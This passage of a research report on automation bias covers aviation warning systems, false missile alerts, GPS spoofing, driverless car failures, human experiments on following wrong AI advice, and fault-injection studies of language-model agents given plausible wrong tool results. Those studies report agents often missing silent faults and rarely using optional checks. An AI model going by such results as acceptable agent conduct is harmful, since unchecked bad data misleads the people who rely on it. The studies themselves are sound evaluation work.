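A full assessment would also need the number of needless recoveries in service and any harm they caused. There is some indirect evidence that pilots do not find them a great burden. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), based on interviews with F-16 pilots, found that activations had not damaged the system's reputation and that pilots tended to attribute its faults to hardware.

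### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same height over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-warning system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio. When two aircraft with TCAS risk colliding, their units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The controller told the Tupolev to descend. SKYbrary's *B752/T154 Skyguide Uberlingen Germany 2002* recounts that his instruction came at about the same time as the TCAS one and that the crew followed it instead. In the timeline from the German investigators, the BFU, one crew member pointed out that "It says 'climb'" and another said that the controller was guiding them down. TCAS instructed the Tupolev crew to climb faster eight seconds before the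 aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, including 60 passengers on the Tupolev, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. They might also have missed each other if the Tupolev had descended as the controller asked while the 757 stayed level. They collided because the crews followed different sources of advice, which led both to descend.

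At the time of the Ueberlingen collision, international rules did not clearly require pilots to follow TCAS over a controller. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, notes that US regulations did require this, but describes the international rules as silent. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU found them ambiguous, and that countries and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, received the most criticism and accepted that it had not been running its training and safety management properly.

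There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board received correct TCAS instructions while a trainee controller gave one of them a conflicting order. Albright reports that the pilots saw each other and the aircraft missed by 35 feet.

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if it conflicts with a controller's.

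One collision and one near miss are too few to show that TCAS is right more often than controllers. The better argument for the rule is that TCAS coordinates the two aircraft, so each crew's manoeuvre is safe only if the other crew also complies. A pilot who decides case by case whether to comply can make the other aircraft's manoeuvre dangerous, even with good judgement. But TCAS depends on the heights that aircraft report to one another, and a false height could make it give both crews the wrong instruction.

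### False missile warnings

In three Cold War incidents, people were right to doubt the automation. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet missile attack because data simulating an attack had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, but officers checked directly with the satellites and radar stations, which had detected no missiles. Within minutes, the officers judged the warning false.

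On 3 June 1980, American command posts saw changing numbers of incoming missiles on their screens, and bomber crews started their engines. The displays at different posts disagreed, and the sensors showed no missiles. A faulty computer chip had been corrupting the missile count in messages that should have contained only zeros. The same fault caused another false warning three days later.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as burning rocket engines. It is unclear whether Petrov prevented a war, because others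 would have decided whether to retaliate, and they might also have waited for the radars.

The officers had good reasons for doubt that did not depend on the alarming display. But no real attack came, so their record cannot show whether they would have recognised one. An officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would also have been right all three times.

The United States seeks confirmation from two kinds of sensor before it treats a warning as a real attack, a practice known as dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch. Ground radars later detect the missile itself by bouncing radio waves off it. Sunlight on a cloud can look like exhaust heat to a satellite, but it does not produce a radar echo like a missile's.

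If the two systems' errors are independent, the protection is very strong. If each system produces two ten-minute false warnings a year, the expected number of overlaps per year is 2 × 2 × 20 minutes ÷ 525,600 minutes, or about one every 6,600 years.

Requiring both systems to confirm an attack raises the chance of missing a real one. If each system would detect 99% of attacks, both would detect about 98%. Confirmation also takes time, because a distant missile stays below a radar's horizon for much of its flight. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast may leave only minutes to respond.

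The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 came from the computers and communications equipment that handled the sensors' data, not from the sensors themselves. If both sensors' data had passed through the same faulty equipment, that equipment could also have produced a false confirmation. The officers found the error because they contacted the sensor sites separately.

### False terrain warnings

Airliners carry a terrain warning system that calls out "PULL UP" when the aircraft seems about to hit the ground. Its basic functions detect the ground directly below. A look-ahead function compares the aircraft's satellite-navigation position with a stored terrain map. Military transmitters near war zones often block satellite-navigation signals (jamming) or replace them with false ones (spoofing). Spoofing can make an aircraft appear to be beside a mountain when it is over the sea.

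CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from the air traffic control industry's association, describes an April 2024 case in which an aircraft's terrain warning sounded at 1,800 feet, in clear weather, after the crew had been cleared to land. The crew climbed to 6,500 feet without first telling the controller, although the published height for an abandoned landing was 2,000 feet. Fortunately, no other aircraft was above them.

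Reported spoofing incidents rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, and reported jamming by 67%, according to IATA. Part of this increase may come from greater awareness, since pilots choose whether to report. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) avoids this problem by using data recorded automatically on aircraft. GPS signal losses rose from 39.9 per 1,000 flights in 2023 to a provisional 57.1 in 2025, a 43% increase. Spoofing may still have grown faster, because a spoofed receiver can keep showing a position without recording a loss.

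In *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, Hunt (2026) quotes a tracking company's founder, who estimates that interference affects about 900 flights a day, which would be a little under 1% of all flights. Finland received 1,704 reports in 2025 and 421 in the first two months of 2026, about one and a half times the 2025 monthly rate.

Most of these events do not set off a terrain warning. CANSO gives the 2024 reports for one control region beside a conflict zone:

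| What was reported | Number |
|---|---|
| All jamming and spoofing reports | 2,653 |
| Aircraft that needed a controller's help to navigate | 513 |
| Departures from the cleared route or height | 50 |
| Terrain warnings | 32 |
| Problems with TCAS | 24 |
| Climbs without clearance | 9 |
| Aircraft too close to each other | 1 |

Terrain warnings appear in 1.2% of the reports. CANSO thinks the true numbers are higher because reporting rules are unclear. If all nine climbs were responses to terrain warnings, crews climbed without clearance after just over a quarter of the reported warnings. One of those climbs led to the case in which two aircraft came too close, at about 38,000 feet. CANSO considers such climbs the most serious effect on air traffic control.

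EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation regulator, points out that a "PULL UP" terrain warning takes priority over a traffic alert. A false terrain warning can therefore send an aircraft towards another one while suppressing the correct traffic alert from TCAS.

Ignoring terrain warnings brings a different danger, because each time a crew is right to do so, the next warning becomes easier to ignore. A British airline pilot told The Guardian about one such case. Years of training had taught the crew to pull back on the controls, but they expected false alerts and knew they were at a safe altitude, so they took no action. OPSGROUP, an organisation of flight crews and operators, reported in 2024 that the number of false alerts was "astounding" and feared that they could undo decades of progress in preventing crashes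 into terrain. In guidance that Hunt quotes, the FAA warns that lost trust can be difficult to regain.

If 99 of every 100 terrain warnings on a route are false, a crew that ignores them all will be right 99% of the time and will fly into a mountain when the warning is real. A crew can't decide whether to obey a warning just from how often such warnings are right, because a crash does far more harm than a needless climb.

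Deciding whether to believe a terrain warning is fairly easy at cruising height. The ordinary altimeter uses air pressure rather than satellites, and if it shows 38,000 feet, the aircraft is above every mountain. The decision is harder during an approach, because the ground is close and interference can still affect the aircraft even if it has left the spoofed area. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. IATA also lists missing terrain warnings among the possible effects, so the absence of a warning does not prove that the aircraft is safe.

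FAA's *GPS Interference* describes the pilot's choice as ignoring the alerts or performing the mandatory evasive manoeuvre, with an aural warning that the crew cannot mute. Official advice tries to prepare crews before they have to choose. In July 2026 EASA recommended that they:

- check the aircraft's position against ground-based radio beacons and watch its estimated uncertainty;
- compare satellite time with another clock;
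- listen closely to the controllers' frequencies near a spoofed area;
- follow the manufacturer's instructions for suspected spoofing and report it in standard phrases.

None of this is mandatory, and EASA does not tell crews to ignore terrain warnings in general. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) suggests switching off the look-ahead function at cruising altitude, but only if the airline has an approved procedure. Crews must then remember to turn it back on before descending. IFALPA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026), a bulletin from the international pilots' federation, recommends resetting the aircraft's systems on the ground after every suspected encounter so that false data do not carry over into the next flight.

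GPS interference has contributed to at least one fatal crash. An Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS near Grozny on 25 December 2024 and failed twice to land in fog. Russian air-defence missiles damaged the aircraft, and at least 38 people died when it crashed in Kazakhstan. Two specialists told Hunt that the crew would probably have landed at Grozny if satellite navigation had been working, but one stressed that interference was not the primary cause. Such a case is hard to classify, and accidents are too rare to show whether crews are gradually losing trust in their warnings.

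### Driverless cars

Driverless cars use trained models to interpret data from their cameras, radars and laser scanners. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. The car dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet and seriously injured her.

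Engineers Cruise hired to investigate found that the pedestrian's legs had been visible to one of the car's cameras, but the software had not correctly identified or tracked her. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a collision because that is normally the cautious response. Here it was dangerous because the car had misjudged what it had hit. A person standing beside the car would have seen the problem at once, but nobody had to approve the movement.

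California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and in November Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar collision that risked serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Regulators have since examined other cases of poor perception and judgement. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 driverless cars after at least 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. In December it recalled software again because its cars had slowed or stopped for school buses and then driven past while the red lights were still flashing. The NTSB opened its own investigation of the school bus cases in January 2026.

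In March 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration expanded an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which a driver must supervise. In the crashes it reviewed, the software either failed to recognise that conditions such as glare were impairing its cameras or warned the driver only just before impact.

All these cases are failures, and regulators receive no reports of the collisions that driverless cars avoided. Waymo's own researchers studied 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025 and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. Waymo has an interest in the result, which applies only to the places and conditions in which its cars operated. The result is still better evidence about overall safety than a list of crashes, though it does not show how often the cars misread a scene without hitting anyone.

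Many companies have not yet identified which AI decisions in their industrial plants they would need to count, so they cannot work out how often those decisions are wrong. Nozomi Networks (2026) reports that only 11.9% of respondents to a survey on AI in industrial cybersecurity had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. Nozomi sponsored the survey with BlastWave. Both companies sell protection for industrial networks and benefit if such gaps look large, so the figure is a rough indication at best.

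## Experiments on whether people catch a wrong machine judgement

Service records rarely show how often people catch an automated system's mistakes. In an experiment, researchers decide when the system will be wrong, so they can count how many errors people catch and how many they follow.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Someone who follows wrong advice makes an error of commission, such as stopping a delivery because a computer wrongly reports a full tank. Someone who misses a problem because the system did not flag it makes an error of omission, such as overlooking a rising level when no alarm has sounded. People can also refuse correct advice, which researchers call disuse or algorithm aversion.

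Supervising an automatic process can also make people less aware of what it is doing. An operator who fills a tank by hand has to track how much fuel has arrived and how much room is left, while one who watches automatic controls do it has less reason to keep track and gets less practice at taking over. If the controls fail, the supervising operator must work out what is happening before acting, often with little time. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

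### Simulated flights with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known early experiment, which compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, eighty students each flew eight short flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red zone.

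Half the students also had an aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them the gauges and the map were always accurate.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
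|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Announced nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

When the aid gave no alert, students using it missed 41% of events, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

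These students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, when both figures were 94%. Errors were more common among those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map.

Over all 100 events, the students with the aid gave five more correct responses than those without it. The emphasis in the 1999 abstract is on the better performance of people without the aid, which was true of the events at which the aid failed. If people kept responding at the rates in the table, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed at more than about a fifth of events. That limit assumes every event matters equally, and it would be much lower if the aid tended to fail in emergencies.

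In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this and later research and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They attributed it largely to attention, since people check their instruments less when an aid seems to be doing it for them and other tasks compete for their time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, notes that the bias also occurs when people have only one task, and that the difficulty of checking the machine's output may contribute.

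### Nurses and a forecast of emergencies

Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses on a task closer to real work (*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, Ohio State University, 2025). Each participant monitored ten patients remotely and rated their concern for each from 0 to 10. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

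Participants always saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and personal details. They worked under four conditions:

- no help from AI;
- an AI forecast, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care soon;
- AI notes marking the data relevant to the patient's condition;
- both the forecast and the notes.

Accurate forecasts improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate forecasts reduced it by more than 100%. The score could fall that far because it was based on the concern ratings, not on a count of right answers. The harm from the worst forecasts was therefore greater than the benefit from accurate ones, though the overall effect in a hospital would depend on how often each occurred.

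The notes were meant to explain the patient's condition, and they did not support the forecast when it was wrong. They still had very little influence on the ratings. The forecast appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said its effect "swept everything else away".

Neither the participants nor the AI was better in every case. Most participants were students, who may defer to the AI more readily than experienced nurses, although the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience.

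### Doctors, pilots and users of language models

Experience reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

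| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Other clinical experiments have found smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from software raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26% across tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and giving drugs.

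In *A Pilot Study*, presented in March 2025, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues compared two kinds of AI assistant by putting 23 pilots in a flight simulator that recreated the conditions of fatal accidents at a mountain airport. One group could question a language model that had access to the aircraft's manuals. The other had LISA, a system the team had built to monitor flight data and give short warnings based on past accidents.

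In the first scenario, the engine lost some power during take-off. The only sign was that the engine speed gauge showed 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. Every pilot in the language-model group took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA stopped in time. The language model answered only when asked, so it could not alert a pilot who had not noticed the gauge.

In the second scenario the engine worked normally, but the pilots had to choose the right runway and flap setting. All the pilots with LISA survived. In the language-model group, nine of the 11 pilots had stopped using the model by then. The other two asked it about the flaps, received wrong advice and crashed. The model recommended a setting that suits most training aircraft but not this one, and many pilots already assumed that setting was right. Five of the nine who did not consult the model also crashed,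 so two cases are too few to tell how much the advice added to the danger.

The results favour LISA partly because its designers chose accidents of the kind it was built to prevent. The designers also gave it accurate flight data, so the experiment does not show what effect its warnings would have if the engine gauge were wrong. The language model was Claude 3 Opus, which is several generations old, and its mistake does not show how often current models would make one.

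A fluent answer can also discourage people from admitting they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment by a team that included Valerio Capraro and Chiara Marcoccia. When people could consult an AI model, the share who answered "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Paying people for correct answers barely helped. The researchers reportedly chose a model that gets most questions of this kind wrong, so these figures show how people react to bad advice, not the average effect of using AI.

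### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking people to decide before they see a machine's recommendation is one way to stop them from simply accepting it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments on this method. The method can make people less likely to accept both correct and wrong advice. Users also found these systems less useful.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how people at the US Military Academy at West Point and the general public responded to AI advice. Participants first made an identification themselves, and some then saw an AI recommendation that contradicted it. The rate of switching to a wrong recommendation was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups refused correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. Because everyone who received advice had already made a choice,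 the experiment cannot show how much deciding first contributed to this result.

Whether people see a machine's advice before or after making their own decision matters more under time pressure. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw a machine's prediction first and were better at rejecting wrong predictions when they had more time. In another, people decided before seeing the advice, and extra time made them more willing to change their answer. Both results suggest that people in a hurry tend to keep the first answer they have, whether it is the machine's or their own. In a third experiment, showing the advice first under time pressure led to faster decisions of similar accuracy. An operator with two minutes to stop an overflow may therefore not have time to make a decision and then reconsider it after seeing the advice.

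### Showing the evidence behind the advice

A system can also organise information and leave the conclusion to people. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this with 35 emergency clinicians, who had limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians worked without help, with an AI summary of the patient's information, or with the summary and a recommendation that was occasionally wrong.

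The 35 clinicians made more correct decisions with the summary and the recommendation together than with no help. The summary alone did not produce a significant improvement, but the two kinds of help did not differ significantly either, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Neither kind of help slowed the clinicians down. The recommendation appeared only at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already reached a view, so it often served as a check on their own decision.

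In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues had people choose uncrewed vehicles for missions in a simulated task. Extra information improved people's decisions only when it came with a recommendation, although they seemed to study it more closely without one. The researchers had expected the information to be most useful to people who received no recommendation.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) used a similar task to test whether people catch wrong recommendations when they can see how the machine reached them. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions, choosing between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Conditions such as rain could change these figures. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. When it was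 wrong, it had left out a condition shown on the map or miscalculated its effect, but the students could see the correct information.

In half the missions, the students could also see which conditions the aid had included and what effect it had assigned to each. About half of the students also saw each recommendation labelled "somewhat" or "highly" confident, and knew that these labels meant 60% and 90%.

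| What students saw | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No label, aid's working hidden | 85% | 72% |
| No label, aid's working shown | 91% | 73% |
| "Somewhat confident" label | 87% | 74% |
| "Highly confident" label | 91% | 64% |

Showing the aid's working helped students accept good advice and, when there were no confidence labels, saved about a second per correct decision. It made almost no difference to how often they rejected bad advice, even though a graph now showed the aid's mistake. At these rates, overall accuracy would be about 82% with the working hidden and 87% with it shown. The same students had averaged 84% in practice missions without the aid, so the aid saved time but did not make them more accurate when its working was hidden.

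*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a similar finding for an aid that recommended manoeuvres to the left or right. People followed 61% of its wrong recommendations when they could see its reasoning and 51% when they could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall, they accepted 75% of the correct recommendations and 57% of the wrong ones, so they were not following the aid blindly.

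### Showing the aid's uncertainty

The confidence labels had no overall benefit in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues. Students questioned advice more when it was labelled "somewhat confident", but they also rejected more of it when it was correct. They followed wrong advice 36% of the time when it was labelled "highly confident" and 26% of the time when it was labelled "somewhat confident".

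Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on how pilots deal with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence in each case were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many always rejected low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

These labels were accurate because the experimenters knew how often the aid was right. A real system that does not account for sensor faults can be overconfident, and a "highly confident" label would then make people less likely to question a dangerous recommendation.

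### Training, reminders and a second person

Skitka's NASA report also covers a second flight experiment, which tested several remedies at once. It involved 144 students, 48 of them working alone and 96 in pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The experimenters gave different groups different training:

| What students learned before the flights | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
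|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to make errors of omission and commission | 2.59 |

Teaching students about the errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third compared with ordinary training. This is only a partial exception to Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias, because the students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions and the training did not help them notice events that the aid failed to announce. The flights came soon after the training, so the effect might fade over months of uneventful work.

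Simply telling students that they must check had no significant effect. Neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

The second person did not significantly reduce errors either. However, this was a demanding test of teamwork, because the co-pilot looked at the same display as the pilot while working through 75 multiplication problems. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment also could not reliably detect an improvement smaller than about one error out of six. The result is a reason not to count a busy colleague at the same screen as an independent check, but it does not show what a reviewer with time and separate evidence could achieve.

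### What happens when failures are rare

The aids in these experiments failed far more often than most real safety equipment. Skitka's was wrong or silent at 12% of events, the one used by Tatasciore and colleagues was wrong in 25% of missions, and the radiologists received wrong suggestions for 30% of the later mammograms. Researchers need frequent failures because each participant can spend only an hour or two on the task. In the earlier example of a tank with a gauge that sticks 1% of the time, the tank is being overfilled in about 11 of every million cases where the gauge reads "normal". At that rate, an experiment in which each participant watched 100 deliveries would need about 900 people to observe one failure.

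Real operators may therefore be worse at catching failures than these results suggest. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less likely to reject wrong advice when they knew the aid was highly reliable, even if they could see its working. An operator who has received thousands of correct readings in a row, and has no experimenter to warn of mistakes, has even less reason to expect an error.

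Other differences between experiments and real work may instead lead experiments to overstate automation bias. Volunteers have little to lose from a wrong answer, and many want to finish quickly. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias in experiments where experts did tasks resembling their own work. The four studies in the survey that found no automation bias all used such experts and tasks. The survey suggests that many participants in earlier studies had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly.

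*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared notes by doctors who had received a language model's report with notes by doctors who had not. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. The doctors were evidently not copying the model's conclusions wholesale, which is somewhat reassuring. But the researchers did not give the doctors false reports, so the trial does not show how many errors they would have caught.

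False sensor readings are also harder to catch than the errors in most of these experiments. The flight students knew that their gauges were always accurate, and the students choosing vehicles could find the aid's mistakes on the map. They only had to look at the correct information and believe it. At Buncefield, the screen and the alarms relied on the same false reading, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

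### How much of this is poor design

Some researchers argue that designers should not blame people for relying on machines that make reliance easy and checking difficult. Evidence on the effort involved in checking supports this view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer of its mistakes when each correction took extra work. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

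This would help explain why the notes in the nurse experiment had so little effect. Participants had to read the notes and compare them with the patient's data, whereas they could get an answer from the red bar at a glance. A display could instead show the user the conflict directly, for example by placing a tank's expected rise in level beside the measured one. Engineers at Ohio State propose a similar principle, that a machine should help people see where its model of the world is wrong even when it has not detected the error.

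Designers can also change when the machine gives its conclusion, or leave the conclusion out. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes an aid for pilots who may need to divert to another airport. The aid supports them throughout the flight but withholds recommendations to avoid biasing their decision.

Display design does not fully explain whether people catch a wrong recommendation. Tatasciore and colleagues put the aid's mistakes in a graph on the same screen and gave feedback after every mission, but students still accepted 27% of the wrong recommendations. People also differ in how they view such aids. In the study by Mastrianni and colleagues, some clinicians liked using the recommendation to check their decision, while others thought it lacked nuance and could bias them. Reminders and explanations both seemed sensible but did little to stop people following wrong advice, so designers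 need to test each display with its intended users, including on cases where the machine is badly wrong.

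## Experiments on whether AI models notice a false reading

Researchers can test AI models much as they test flight students and nurses, by choosing in advance when to give them false information. This is called fault injection, and with software it is easy to repeat thousands of times. Most of the experiments use language-model agents, which get information and take actions by calling tools. These are other programs, such as a calculator, a booking system or a database of instrument readings. An agent would also receive a tank's level as a number returned by a tool.

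### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks involving simulated file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and vehicle controls. In four-fifths of the 1,920 trials, one tool was set to fail once, partway through the task. Some failures were open, meaning the tool timed out, disappeared, or rejected a call because a parameter had been renamed. Others were silent, meaning the tool gave no error message and returned a well-formed but wrong result, such as a number 20% to 60% away from the true one or a list with an item missing.

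A separate language model, which was not told whether there was a fault, read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

The three kinds of explicit error produced almost identical rates, from 91.2% to 91.6%, although each required a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message rather than to the content a tool returns. To notice a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else. In one of Kraishan's examples, the fuel level is higher than the tank can hold.

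The agents also complained about 26.8% of the correct results. If they would have complained about the same share of wrong values for unrelated reasons, they detected only about 44% of the wrong values ((0.588 − 0.268) ÷ (1 − 0.268)). Such an agent would be of limited help with the gauge that sticks 1% of the time. A complaint would raise the probability that the gauge is stuck from 1% to about 2.2%, and no complaint would lower it to about 0.6%.

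These figures are approximate. With only 24 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of detecting wrong values runs from 46% to 71%. The judging model agreed with a human on 86% of the trials both coded. An agent that noticed an error but didn't mention it counted as having missed it.

The wrong values had little effect on what the agents did. When an agent received a wrong value, it left the files, bookings and accounts in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, close to the 63.3% rate at which two fault-free runs matched each other. Kraishan warns against taking too much reassurance from this, because an agent can leave everything in order and still give the user a wrong number. That would matter more in a control room, where operators act on the numbers they receive.

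### More reasoning and a reminder to check

Three of Kraishan's models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Each had a non-reasoning counterpart from the same family. The reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered from the faults about equally well.

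The gap in noticing faults was 16.6 points for the Qwen models, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek difference could easily be due to chance, and the Claude difference was not significant in one of the two analyses. The comparison covers only three pairs of models, all well behind the best ones of late 2026, so it cannot show that reasoning generally makes a model less likely to notice faults. It is still a reason for operators not to assume that a reasoning model will be better at spotting bad data.

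Kraishan also added a line to the Claude models' instructions asking them to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. This had no significant effect on detection of silent faults, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The word "Verify" had just as little effect on the students in Skitka's flight simulator. Kraishan notes that a short warning did help models catch silent errors in an earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues. But those models only had to judge a single result, whereas Kraishan's had to spot the error while carrying out a longer plan.

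### A compulsory second look

A check that the model cannot skip may work better than a reminder. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 5, on 31 mathematics problems. The models had tools for calculation and algebra, and a hidden program replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong one.

Under the compulsory check, a model that submitted an answer received a message telling it to review its work and submit again. In one of two optional checks, the model could ask a fresh copy of itself to review a result. In the other, it could test the result with a different operation, such as substituting a solution back into the equation.

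| Checking | Haiku 4.5 answered correctly | Sonnet 5 answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% (21 of 29) | 81.5% (22 of 27) |
| Compulsory review | 100% (28 of 28) | 100% (27 of 27) |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 80.0% (20 of 25) |
| Optional test by another method | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 84.6% (22 of 26) |

When the tools worked properly, both models solved every graded problem without any check.

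The optional checks made little difference because the models seldom used them. They called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 trials and the other test in 19 of 55. Across these trials, models were right in 76 of the 78 where they checked in any way, including by redoing the calculation, and in 12 of the 31 where they did not. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of checking, since a model may be more likely to check when the error is easy to see.

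The perfect score with compulsory review also needs some caution, because the tool gave a wrong result only once, so a model that repeated the call received the true value. This happened in 11 of the 55 trials. If all 11 had failed instead, the success rate would have been 80%, close to the two models' average of 77% with no check. That is a worst case, because the model had sometimes found the error before repeating the call. In one trial, Sonnet worked out that 2 × 3² − 2 is 16, not 88/5, and then ran the tool again to confirm it.

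A gauge stuck at 15 m would still show 15 m if the model checked it again. The model could work out the answers to most of these problems by itself, but not the level in a tank. A compulsory check on a tank reading would therefore have to make the model use other evidence, such as the amount of fuel delivered.

The required review caused few false alarms. Each model wrongly flagged a correct tool result in 1 of 31 trials, and neither gave a wrong answer because of it.

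### Seven kilometres in ten minutes

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested whether agents stop when they should. They built 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is straightforward, and the other is almost the same but contains a reason to refuse or ask a question. An agent passes only if it completes the first and holds back on the second. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories, with an average of 28%.

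In one task with conflicting evidence, an assistant had to reconcile a person's heart-rate peaks with records of their location and symptoms. The person was supposedly on foot, but two GPS entries within ten minutes were about 7 km apart, a speed of about 42 km/h. None of the models questioned this. The paper names ten models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but also gives the number as eleven.

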